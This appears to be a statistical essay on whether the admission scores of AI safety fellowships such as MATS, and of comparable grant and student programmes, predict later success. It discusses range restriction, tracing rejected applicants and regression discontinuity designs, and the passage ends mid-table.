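After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software-engineering ability, and its winter 2027 round includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for applicants who reach the empirical work test. A longer and more realistic exercise could do better or worse than the CodeSignal test, and the old correlations can't show which. AI systems complicate this further. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test that more than 1,000 candidates for Anthropic's performance-engineering team have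 completed, and warns that a test that separates people well today may be trivial for future models.

### How much of a rating an application predicts

MATS also tried to predict the mentors' average rating from everything in the application. For cohort 7.0, the predictors it lists are the coding score, education, and the numbers of skills or topics the applicant had only encountered, had applied, and had mastered. For the next two cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation.

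| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | *R*² | *R*² expected from useless predictors | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

MATS concludes that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings. Its unadjusted figures are 34% and 26%, so the claim holds only after adjustment for the number of predictors. The sample sizes are also uncertain. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which summarises the same regressions, gives 37 fellows for cohort 7.0 and 58 for cohort 8.0.

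The reviewers' scores account for most of the predictive power. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests those four scores alone and finds an *R*² of 0.16 among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 among 59 in cohort 9.0. Useless predictors would fit that well less than 1% of the time in cohort 8.0 and about 2.5% of the time in cohort 9.0. Adjusted for the number of predictors, both values are about 0.12. The three counts of skills did no better than chance, with an *R*² of 0.05 in cohort 8.0 and 0.06 in cohort 9.0. MATS cautions that this isn't a fair test of its new process, which turns the counts into much richer scores before using them.

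Human reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings in two successive cohorts, which is the best evidence in the analysis that MATS's selection works. An *R*² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. If that held among all applicants, admitting the top 13% on the combined score would produce fellows whose ratings averaged about 0.57 standard deviations above the average applicant's. The true figure is probably higher, because the 0.35 comes from people MATS had already selected partly on these qualities. However, mentors may have seen the scores, and a mentor who knows that reviewers liked someone may rate them more kindly.

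MATS concludes, more pessimistically, that selecting from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and that a rubric can at most identify the people least likely to succeed. The second claim doesn't follow, because the regressions include nobody from the bottom of the applicant pool and so contain no evidence about how well a rubric identifies weak applicants. An adjusted *R*² of 0.12 is also better than it sounds. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.50, no score could explain more than half of their variation, and 0.12 is about a quarter of that.

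MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from cohort 9.0 by who had vouched for them. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Given the spread of that cohort's ratings, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and adding this referee type to a regression with the four reviewers' scores raised *R*² by 0.000. MATS still recommends showing reviewers whether an applicant has such a referee. It does not discuss a larger difference in the same table. The 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, half a point below everyone else, which is about two standard errors. MATS compared seven kinds of referee, so one gap of that size could easily be chance. It could also come from the admission trade-off, if mentors accepted weaker applicants who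 had impressive academic referees.

Average ratings can't show whether selection has improved either. MATS calls them "remarkably stable" from cohort 6.0 to 9.0 and infers that the applicant pool, rather than the rubric, limits quality. Yet the average rose by about 2.5 standard errors, from 7.16 in cohort 8.0 to 7.52 in cohort 9.0, the first with partial central review. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher also rose, from 25% to 40%. Better selection could explain the increase, but so could more generous mentors, because different people rated the two cohorts.

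### Predicting papers

The next outcome is whether a fellow published anything after the programme. MATS used the same kinds of predictors and reports AUCs that look respectable, but overfitting inflates them. For cohort 9.0, nine useless predictors would give an expected *R*² of 9/86, or 10.5%. Since 13 of the 87 fellows published, that is equivalent to an AUC of 0.75, assuming the model's scores follow bell curves.

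| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Predictors | AUC that MATS reports | AUC expected from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A model with no signal would have produced the results that MATS reads as "moderate signal". In cohort 8.0 the AUC is lower than useless predictors should give, probably because the model had less freedom to fit the data than this calculation assumes. MATS's summary says that MATS filled in missing values with averages, which would leave some predictors with little variation, but the report on publications says that it dropped people with missing values.

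MATS advises keeping the reviewers' score for publication record because it contributed most to these models in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. That may be good advice, since past publication is a plausible sign of future publication, and the score belongs to the set that predicted mentors' ratings. But the AUCs for publication don't support the advice. Testing that score alone, with no fitted weights, would be much more convincing.

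### Agreement with the selectors

The highest figure in the analysis is an AUC of 0.82 (interval 0.79 to 0.86) for how well the summer 2026 composite predicted which of the 1,683 empirical-track applicants would be ranked by at least one stream. Since a mentor's ranking is itself a selection score, this AUC measures only how well the composite agreed with the mentors.

Even as a measure of agreement, it's inflated, because people whom the composite kept from the mentors could hardly appear in a ranking. Suppose that MATS had handed out composites at random and let the top 791 through, the number who actually reached mentor review, and that mentors had then ranked 147 of them with no regard to the score. Each ranked applicant would outscore all 892 people stopped at the gate and, on average, half of the other 644 at mentor review. The AUC would be

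(892 + 322) / 1,536 ≈ 0.79

So a composite of random numbers would have scored almost as well as the real one. Among the 791 alone, the AUC was 0.68, which MATS rightly calls the more honest test. It shows that mentors tended to like the people who scored well on the rubric.

MATS used the same measure to judge other parts of the process. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 for the coding score and finds that adding it to the composite improves the prediction of rankings by only 0.01. Adding the research-taste test improves it by about 0.05, with an interval that just includes zero. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants who scored in the test's top tier and 12% of those who scored in its lowest. The test's scores correlated at only 0.03 with the composite, so the two measure different things. It is still unknown whether either one predicts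 good research.

MATS also looked for the weights that would best match the mentors' choices. The new weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71 and gave the machine-learning engineering grade a negative coefficient. Preferences also differed by field. Mentors working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. Retuning the composite to fit such preferences would save mentors' time, but it would also reproduce any mistakes they made, and reproducing those mistakes would raise the AUC.

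Comparing how often two groups are ranked can mislead when their composites differ. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked five of the 14 applicants who bypassed the composite because of a top-tenth coding score, and none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composites. MATS says that the special route added clear value. But those regular entrants had an average composite of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 for everyone at mentor review. A fairer benchmark is the 19% of everyone at mentor review whom streams ranked. If the strong coders had the same chance, five or more of the 14 would get a ranking about 10% of the time.

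Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process, had 23 trainees among the applicants. Nine passed the composite and 14 failed it, and almost the same share of each group earned a ranking (56% and 57%). His own process probably accounts for most of those rankings, so the comparison shows that one mentor disagreed with the rubric, but not which was right.

One stream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, gives selected applicants a five-hour research-engineering exercise. Because the exercise was designed separately from MATS's rubric, it comes closer to an independent check. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite with the results of the 87 people who completed the exercise.

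| Selection score | Correlation with the exercise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Coding test | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Software-engineering grade | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering grade | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Mathematics grade | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| Soft-skills grade | −0.09 | −0.29 to 0.12 |

All six intervals include zero. That's weak evidence against the composite, as MATS acknowledges, because everyone who sat the exercise had already passed several cuts. If the stream had invited the people with the highest composites, about 5% of the track, a true correlation of 0.50 would have appeared as about 0.21, well inside the interval. The invitations seem to have followed the composite more loosely. The 87 averaged 2.73, compared with 2.46 for everyone at mentor review and 1.78 for those who didn't get that far. MATS gives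 no standard deviations for these groups, so outsiders can't calculate the right correction.

The mathematics grade gave the most surprising result. A fellow with an above-median exercise score had a higher mathematics grade than a fellow below the median only 34% of the time, and the interval, 23% to 46%, excludes an even chance. Compensatory selection would produce this pattern if the stream invited people who were strong in either mathematics or engineering, since the strong mathematicians among them would tend to be weaker engineers. The exercise is also a selection score, which applicants earn in one sitting before the programme begins. A good correlation with it would have shown that two measures of engineering ability agree, but research ability would still need a separate test.

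### Interview scores at two student fellowships

Before MATS did this work, two student groups checked their own admissions. Both ran introductory fellowships on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The fellowships were discussion courses with no research component, but their organisers faced the same statistical problems with even smaller samples.

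The Yale group interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and admitted the 15 or so with the highest totals each time. Later it ranked each cohort by engagement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out of the fellowship, and correlated this ranking with the ranking by total score.

| Round | Interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
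| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers had been among the few to recommend selective student fellowships. They withdrew that recommendation, partly because some people who had barely got in had become very involved. One reader replied that range restriction could explain the result. Another compared it to professional basketball, where height and pay are barely related among players but teams would be unwise to ignore height. The organisers answered that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, and that after several cohorts with no sign that the interviews worked, they no longer thought interviewing was worth the time.

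Both sides had a point. The interview total alone decided who got in, so Thorndike's correction suits this case much better than it suits MATS. With 15 fellows in each round, the pooled correlation is about −0.05, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.24. Correcting the upper limit for the shares admitted gives a true validity of roughly 0.36, so the interviews could have been moderately useful. The organisers also argued that if their scores couldn't distinguish between the people they had admitted, they had no reason to think that the last person admitted was better than the first one rejected. This argument is stronger than the replies acknowledged, because selection on a score lowers the correlation without changing the slope. However, about 60 people are too few to estimate the slope precisely.

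The group then decided to accept everyone above a basic standard. It had six volunteer discussion leaders and could take 30 people, so admitting one more person took little extra effort. That policy would be harder to adopt for a fellowship that gives each person a senior researcher's time.

A similar group at the London School of Economics (LSE) rejected about 60% of its applicants and found that its application scores did predict performance. Fellows whose total score was one standard deviation higher did about 0.6 standard deviations better on an overall measure of engagement and the quality of their contributions to discussion. The total score explained about 35% of the variation, and splitting it into its components raised this to 69%. Small samples inflate such figures. With 15 fellows, six predictors unrelated to performance would explain 43% of the variation on average, and adjusting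 for the number of predictors would reduce the 69% to 46%.

Most of the total score's predictive power came from the interview score, and the group proposed giving the interview nearly all the weight in future. But the LSE interview was a group discussion among four to six applicants while a facilitator took notes, and facilitators also judged the fellows' contributions during the course. The same people may therefore have scored the same behaviour twice, which would raise the correlation whether or not they judged well. The total score did not predict engagement when engagement was considered alone. A high interview score went with about one standard deviation more engagement, and a high written score with about one standard deviation less. The organiser who did the analysis attributed these odd results to measurement error or the small sample.

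That organiser also played down selection bias because the group hadn't rejected the vast majority of applicants, but rejecting 60% is enough to matter. It cuts the spread of scores among those admitted to 0.56 of its original width, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.17. Across all applicants, those admitted were 35% more likely to engage with the group, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for application scores. The group may have picked people who would have engaged anyway, but with so few people a real effect could disappear just as easily.

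### One researcher's first impressions

Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that newcomers take rejection too seriously, given how unreliable the judgements behind it are. The appendix to his post, *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, contains the 60 pairs of ratings in which an anonymous senior researcher compared newcomers' early promise with their later promise. Unlike the fellowship studies, it included people whether or not a programme had admitted them, provided they were junior and already motivated by AI safety, so no admission cut-off narrowed the group. However, getting a meeting with a senior researcher is also a filter.

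Before giving the later ratings, the researcher often looked up online what people had done since the meeting. People with the highest first ratings mostly kept them or dropped slightly, while those with low first ratings varied much more and tended to rise. The researcher attributed both patterns to regression towards the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Being rated among the most promising both times meant, roughly, that someone was more likely than not to get a job at an AI safety organisation but probably would not become a top researcher. The researcher later suspected that even this was too generous.

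The published figures don't include a correlation, but the changes put some limits on it. If the two sets of ratings have the same standard deviation, σ, then the variance of the changes is 2σ²(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between first and later ratings. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so

*r* = 1 − 1.37² / (2σ²)

The researcher said most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the ratings followed a bell curve and 70% of them fell in that range, σ is about 1.45 and *r* is about 0.55. If 80% did, *r* is about 0.31, and if 90% did, it is slightly negative. First impressions could therefore have been anything from quite informative to worthless, depending on the exact percentage, which the researcher didn't report. Hindsight probably also raised *r*.

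## Following up rejected applicants

Programmes record outcomes almost entirely for the people they admit, so the selection decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes can be used to evaluate them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, a name from research on bail. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them.

### How far the missing outcomes could move the answer

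Suppose 200 people apply to a programme and take a coding test, which 80 pass and 120 fail. The programme admits 30 who passed and 10 who failed. Its outcome measure is whether someone works in AI safety two years later, and for now suppose that attending the programme doesn't affect this. Of those admitted, 21 who passed and 5 who failed end up in the field. The test correctly predicted the outcome for the 21 who passed and entered the field and the 5 who failed and didn't, which is 26 of the 40, or 65%.

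Of the other 160 applicants, 50 passed and 110 failed. The table shows how accurate the test would be among all 200 under different assumptions about these 160.

| Assumption about the rejected applicants | Successes among the 50 who passed | Successes among the 110 who failed | Test right about | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for the test | 50 | 0 | 186 of 200 | 93% |
| They do worse than those admitted | 20 | 11 | 145 of 200 | 73% |
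| They do as well as those admitted with the same result | 35 | 55 | 116 of 200 | 58% |
| Worst case for the test | 0 | 110 | 26 of 200 | 13% |

Statisticians call the top and bottom figures worst-case bounds. They are 80 percentage points apart because outcomes are missing for 80% of applicants. If MATS calculated these bounds for summer 2026 using outcomes only for people with offers, they would be 94 points apart. Both extremes are implausible, but the two middle rows are plausible and fall on either side of the 65% the programme would normally report.

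Tracing people narrows the range without any assumptions about them. If the programme in the example found out what happened to 128 of the 160, the bounds would be only 16 points apart.

### What programmes publish

In September 2026 an independent evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes had published about their results. None had published a follow-up of rejected applicants, a matched control group or a randomised comparison. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own estimates. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

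The audit's 17 entries cover 14 organisations, because four of the entries are Kairos, which runs SPAR, and three of its programmes. The audit also covers only published material. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. One of those may include a comparison group, but other programmes can't learn from it or check it.

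Kidd also objected that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that they would never have entered the field without it. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The auditor answered that speed is easy to compare. An evaluator can record how long fellows and rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field.

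In response to the audit, ML4Good published its impact assessment, including a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome. It said it would aim to publish a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next cohort. MATS said it was updating its impact analysis but didn't promise a comparison group.

Another participant in the discussion warned that a programme could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. To prevent that, a programme's advance commitment should also specify which rejected applicants it will trace.

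### Finding people and recording what they did

A follow-up starts with records that programmes often already hold: every score and ranking, the decision and its date, and which version of each test the applicant took. The evaluator then counts everyone's time from the decision date, because counting from the end of the programme would give fellows several extra months to find a job or finish a paper.

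Programmes can trace a sample of rejected applicants instead of all of them. MATS turned away 2,077 people in summer 2026. If it looked up a random 300 and found 10% working in AI safety, the standard error would be 1.7 percentage points. At ten minutes a person, the search would take 50 hours. MATS could also sample high scorers more heavily, since successes are probably more common among them, and correct for that when it calculates averages.

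Much of the information is public. Kairos recently identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each person it had flagged. This method works well for a minimum count, but it could mislead in a comparison between fellows and rejected applicants, because nobody checks the people the agent didn't flag. If fellows are easier to find online, the search will miss more successes among the rejected applicants. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged people in both groups.

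Fellows are probably easier to find than rejected applicants. Someone who assembled 647 alumni profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships included only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that the profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni. People don't list rejections, so only the programme's own records can identify the comparison group.

The next table shows how much the results can depend on how an evaluator treats untraced people. Suppose the evaluator traces 95 of 100 fellows and finds 57 working in AI safety, and traces 180 of 300 rejected applicants and finds 36 working in AI safety.

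| Treatment of the people nobody could trace | Fellows in AI safety | Rejected applicants in AI safety | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Count them all as outside the field | 57% | 12% | 45 |
| Worst case for the programme | 57% | 52% | 5 |
| Best case for the programme | 62% | 12% | 50 |

MATS counted missing answers as "no" when it analysed its 2025 alumni survey, which 123 people answered. This lowers its figures for funding and publication, while successful alumni being more likely to respond raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. In a comparison between groups, counting missing answers as "no" makes whichever group is harder to trace look less successful than it is.

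A second, more thorough search gives better evidence than any rule for filling in missing outcomes. The evaluator could pick 40 of the 120 untraced applicants at random and email them, ask their referees or offer payment. One participant in the discussion of the audit suggested $50 for completing a survey. If 4 of the 40 turned out to be in the field, the estimate for all 120 would be 12, and the estimated share of rejected applicants in the field would be (36 + 12) / 300 = 16%.

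Programmes also need a legal basis for this follow-up, because applicants supplied their details for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. The auditor recommended either asking for fresh consent or documenting a "legitimate interest", which UK and EU data-protection law accepts as grounds for some uses of personal data without consent. The analysis should use codes instead of names and not report on any individual. For future rounds, a consent tick-box on the application form would be enough. It would also give better data than a request sent after the decision, since people who have just been rejected may be less willing to agree.

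Whoever records the outcomes shouldn't know who got in, because deciding whether a job counts as AI safety work takes judgement. A colleague can first delete the fellowship from each CV. The evaluator should also decide beforehand whether to count papers written during the fellowship. If they count, the comparison will partly measure the benefit of being given a mentor and a project.

Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, that could make rejected applicants easier to trace. It will hold information about participants in different programmes and about job applicants. Kairos is piloting it with several organisations in the United States and has said that it could become a way to track the impact of programmes. People will be able to see their profiles, add to them or opt out.

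The opt-out would leave gaps in a follow-up, and these may be larger among rejected applicants. The database's main purpose, helping organisations find people to hire, could cause a more serious problem. If employers could see programmes' scores there, high scorers might get jobs because of their scores, and the scores would then appear to have predicted success. Evaluators would need to hide the scores from employers until the study ended.

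### Rejected applicants did not receive the programme

Even if every rejected applicant were traced, the gap between admitted and rejected people would still combine how well the programme chose with how much it helped, as in the invented table of six applicants. Rejection may also harm people by discouraging them from trying again, which would make the programme look more helpful than it is.

A small gap between fellows and rejected applicants is more informative than a large one. If a programme chooses no worse than chance and does its fellows no harm, its selection and its teaching each add zero or more to the gap, so neither can account for more than the whole gap. If fellows did only five points better than rejected applicants, selection and teaching together could account for at most five points.

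Research funders were making comparisons like this before AI safety programmes existed. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, followed applicants to two schemes run by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). One gives fellowships to recent doctoral graduates, and the other supports young group leaders. In both schemes, an expert interviewed each applicant and every committee member scored them from 1 to 10.

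The study counted the papers that applicants published over roughly the next five to seven years and the citations to those papers. It also compared the applicants' *h* index, which is 5 for a researcher with five papers that each have at least five citations. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Fellowships, 1998 | Young group leaders, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and rejected applicants | 130 and 538 | 39 and 258 |
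| Approved applicants' lead in citations to papers from before they applied | 53% (28% to 82%) | 41% (16% to 71%) |
| Their lead in number of papers afterwards | 31% (15% to 50%) | 31% (3% to 65%) |
| Their lead in citations to those later papers | 22% (1% to 46%) | 49% (17% to 89%) |
| Rejected applicants who equalled or beat the median approved applicant on the *h* index | 48% | 32% |
| Approved applicants who did no better than the median rejected applicant | 37% | 26% |

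Bornmann and colleagues concluded that the committees chose better scientists on average, and acknowledged that funding might explain part of the later lead. Citations to earlier papers help separate the two effects, because EMBO's money can't have improved work that applicants had already published. Approved fellowship applicants were already well ahead on those citations, and their citation lead was smaller afterwards, which suggests that much of the difference came from selection. This evidence is imperfect because the study counted citations to the early papers up to 2006, and an EMBO fellowship may have drawn attention to them.

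A lottery gives a benchmark for the last two rows. If EMBO had chosen at random, about half the rejected applicants would have equalled or beaten the median approved applicant, or slightly more because the *h* index produces many ties. The actual figure for the fellowships was 48%, barely better than a lottery. The committee did better with young group leaders, which Bornmann and colleagues attribute to the group leaders' longer publication records. Most applicants to AI safety programmes have shorter records than either group.

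Dutch studies came to a less favourable conclusion. In *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009) found that the Dutch research council for the economic and social sciences could separate applicants with above-average past performance from those below average, but that within the above-average group past performance had no relation to who got a grant. In *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015) followed 260 applications for early-career grants in three social sciences for about ten years. The grant decisions predicted later performance weakly to moderately when the study compared grant holders with all unsuccessful applicants, but not at all when it compared them with the best-performing unsuccessful applicants. Grant holders nonetheless had better careers.

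The EMBO and Dutch results are compatible, because a committee can be good at removing weak applicants and poor at choosing among strong ones. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* points out that the EMBO study compared successful applicants with everyone rejected, whereas the less favourable comparisons used only the strongest of the rejected. Evaluators must pick the strongest rejected applicants using information from before the decision. If they pick the people who later did best, selection will look worthless even when it works, because the top quarter of almost any group will outdo the average of another.

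Melin and Danell (2006) studied the final round of a prestigious Swedish grant, in which half of the 40 remaining young researchers received funding. They found no particular differences in scientific merit between the two halves. A few years later, the funded half had been more successful in many ways, including further funding and international collaboration. Since the groups looked alike at the start, a programme effect is a more likely explanation here than in the EMBO study. But 40 people is a small sample, and the committee may have noticed differences that the records didn't show. The AI safety audit proposed a related design, which compares applicants on either side of the admission cut-off.

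### What scores predict among the rejected

Evaluators can avoid the programme effect by studying only rejected applicants. None of them attended, so if the higher scorers do better, the programme can't be the reason. Rejected applicants' scores are also much more spread out than the fellows'.

In the earlier example of a programme that admits the top 5.5% of applicants on one score, the spread of scores among fellows was 0.38 times the spread among all applicants, while among the rejected 94.5% it is 0.89 times. The next table compares what an evaluator would see in each group in the two earlier examples where a score has a true validity of 0.30.

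| Group | Admission on one score, top 5.5% | Admission on the sum of two scores, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Admitted | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Rejected | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The trade-off between strengths that produces the −0.05 is much weaker among the rejected, because removing a tenth of the applicants changes the remaining group far less than removing nine-tenths does.

Detecting the correlation of 0.12 takes about 570 fellows, but detecting 0.27 takes only about 105 rejected applicants. A yes-or-no outcome, such as having an AI safety job, requires more people because few rejected applicants will have such a job. If 10% of them do, the evaluator needs about 310 people, and if 5% do, about 480. MATS rejected more than four times that many people in a single round.

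This analysis tests only whether a score predicts how people do without the programme, and the people who do well alone may not be the ones who would gain most from a mentor. It also provides little evidence about differences among the highest scorers, since most of them got in. Employers may repeat a programme's mistakes, so a blind panel's ratings of papers would be a better outcome measure than jobs.

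Still, a score that did not predict later outcomes among hundreds of rejected applicants would be hard to defend. A programme could run this test on past rounds without changing any admission decisions.

### Rejected once and admitted later

Some rejected applicants receive similar training. *Career Decisions of Unaccepted Applicants to Medical School* describes a 1973 survey of people who had failed to get into an American medical school for the 1971–72 year. Of these 16,837 people, 1,933 responded as part of a national sample. Most had reapplied, and 27% had by then got into a school in the United States or abroad. About half of those still without a place were studying or working in a health-related field. An evaluator who treated all the respondents as untrained would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them.

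Many fellows also attend more than one AI safety fellowship. In the collection of 647 alumni profiles, 12% of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did one afterwards. A follow-up should therefore record any other programmes the rejected applicants attended.

Applicants whom one programme rejected and another admitted are useful to compare with the first programme's fellows because they also had a mentor and a project. If they do as well as those fellows, the first programme rejected some people it should have wanted. The comparison doesn't show how many, because these applicants persisted after a rejection, may have improved in the meantime and passed another programme's selection. The typical rejected applicant would probably have done less well.

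Programmes could learn more by sharing scores for research. Many people apply to several fellowships, so reliability could be estimated by comparing two programmes' ratings of the same people. One programme's scores could also be compared with outcomes among another programme's fellows. The second programme didn't select on those scores, so its selection would usually narrow their range less than the first programme's did.

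The most revealing case comes from the University of Texas Medical School at Houston, which had already selected 150 students in 1979 when it had to expand its class to 200. It filled the extra places with 50 applicants it had initially rejected. The school had interviewed and ranked about 800 people. The original 150 had come from roughly the top 350, and most of the later 50 had come from the bottom 100. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that the two groups showed no meaningful differences in dropout rates, in preclinical or clinical performance, or in the first year of training after graduation.

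Both groups attended the same school, so there is no programme effect to separate from selection. The study is small, but it could still have detected a useful ranking because the two groups were ranked so far apart. If rankings and performance follow bell curves, the groups were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on the ranking. A validity of 0.30 would then have put them 0.76 standard deviations apart on performance. The standard error of a difference between groups of 150 and 50 is about 0.16, so the study would very probably have detected a gap that size. If the observed gap was close to zero, the validity was probably below about 0.13.

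That result applies to ranking people who had already earned an interview. Grades and test scores had determined who got that far, so the study can't show how applicants screened out earlier would have done. Medical schools also teach a fixed curriculum that most students complete, whereas a research fellowship may depend much more on a few exceptional people.

### Selection models and weighting

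Statisticians have also tried to correct the admitted group's data without following up rejected applicants. One method, weighting, estimates how all applicants would have done in the programme by using each fellow to represent similar applicants who were rejected. A fellow who had a one-in-ten chance of admission counts ten times.

| Score band | Applicants | Admitted | Successes among the admitted | Weight on each fellow |
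|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Middle | 400 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 500 | 0 | unknown | none possible |

The unweighted success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Weighting gives (40 × 2 + 20 × 10) / 500 = 56% for the high and middle bands together. The low band has no fellows to weight. Depending on how its 500 applicants would have done, the rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 28% to 78%, and no calculation on the 90 fellows can narrow that range.

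A few fellows with large weights can also dominate the weighted result. In this example, the 90 fellows give an estimate about as precise as 60 equally weighted fellows would. Weighting also assumes that, within a band, admission was unrelated to anything else that affects success. If a mentor interviews applicants and picks the most impressive, that assumption fails, and the fellows admitted from the middle band will make the whole band look too good.

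Selection models try to account for selectors' impressions that nobody recorded. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. The evaluator first uses all applicants' scores to estimate each person's chance of admission. Someone who got in despite a 5% chance must have impressed the selectors in ways that the records missed. If those impressions follow a bell curve, they were on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.2 for someone who had a 90% chance. The evaluator adds this estimate to the regression that predicts fellows' outcomes from their scores, so that the effect of a good interview is not mistaken for the effect of a low score.

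The method needs a variable that affected admission but has no bearing on later success. Reviewer generosity would qualify if a programme assigned applications to reviewers at random and some reviewers were more generous than others. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, and a small departure from that curve can change the answer a great deal. The model will also produce a figure for applicants who had no chance of admission, but only by extrapolating beyond the data.

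Both methods therefore work best when a programme gives some applicants at every score a real chance of admission. MATS came close in summer 2026, when it sent mentors 118 applicants with low composite scores. But the mentors chose among them on other grounds, so the results of any who became fellows will show how low scorers do when a mentor likes them, which may differ considerably from how low scorers do in general. A marginal lottery, which covers only applicants near the cut-off, would remove the effect of mentors' preferences but provide no evidence about applicants far below it.

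## Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off

If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, an applicant with 71 gets a place and one with 69 doesn't, although the two are probably about equally able. If people just above the cut-off later do much better than near misses (applicants rejected just below it), the programme is the likely reason. Studies that rely on this comparison use a regression discontinuity design. The auditor of the 17 AI safety programmes recommended this design because it estimates the programme effect without changing who gets in.

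### How the design separates the programme from the score

Suppose the cut-off is a score of 70, and 18 months after the decision an evaluator records which applicants who scored between 60 and 80 have a job in AI safety. Among rejected applicants, the share with such a job rises steadily from 20% at a score of 60 to 30% just below 70. Among admitted applicants, it rises steadily from 45% at 70 to 55% at 80. The evaluator fits a line to each group and finds a gap of 15 percentage points between the lines at the cut-off. The group averages, 50% for admitted applicants and 25% for rejected ones, differ by 25 percentage points, but 10 of those points reflect the admitted applicants' higher scores.

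In symbols, the evaluator estimates

outcome = *a* + *d* × admitted + *b* × (score − cut-off) + *c* × admitted × (score − cut-off) + everything else

where "admitted" is 1 for people at or above the cut-off and 0 for the others. Here *a* is the expected outcome just below the cut-off (30%), *b* is the slope among rejected applicants (one percentage point per point of score), and *c* is the difference between the two slopes (zero). The jump, *d*, is the programme effect of 15 points.

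The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. If reviewers know where the line is and raise their favourites' scores to get them over it, the people just above it will differ from those just below. Evaluators can look for this by checking whether unusually many people scored just above the line, and whether applicants on either side had similar records before they applied. The design also works for courses that admit everyone who meets a fixed standard.

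Many programmes also make exceptions, admitting some people below the line and rejecting some above it. Evaluators then use a "fuzzy" version:

programme effect = jump in the outcome / jump in the admission rate

If crossing the cut-off raises the chance of admission from 10% to 70% and the share of applicants with jobs by 9 percentage points, the effect of admission is 9 / 0.6 = 15 percentage points for those whose admission depended on crossing it.

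This comparison estimates the effect of the programme, not the validity of the score. If the score predicted nothing but the programme helped participants, a plot of outcomes against scores would show two flat lines with a jump at the cut-off. An excellent score at a programme that taught nothing would give one steep line with no jump. The slopes give some information about validity, but they are hard to estimate from a narrow band of scores.

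An evaluator could still use the programme effect to judge selection, by subtracting it from the gap in outcomes between admitted and rejected applicants to leave the part due to selection. But a comparison at the cut-off estimates the effect only for people near it, so the subtraction assumes that the programme helps its strongest fellows as much as it helps those near the cut-off.

### Dutch early-career grants

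The Dutch research council, NWO, gives grants of €250,000 to recent PhD graduates and funds applications strictly in order of evaluation score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two applicants ranked just above each funding line with the two ranked just below it.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
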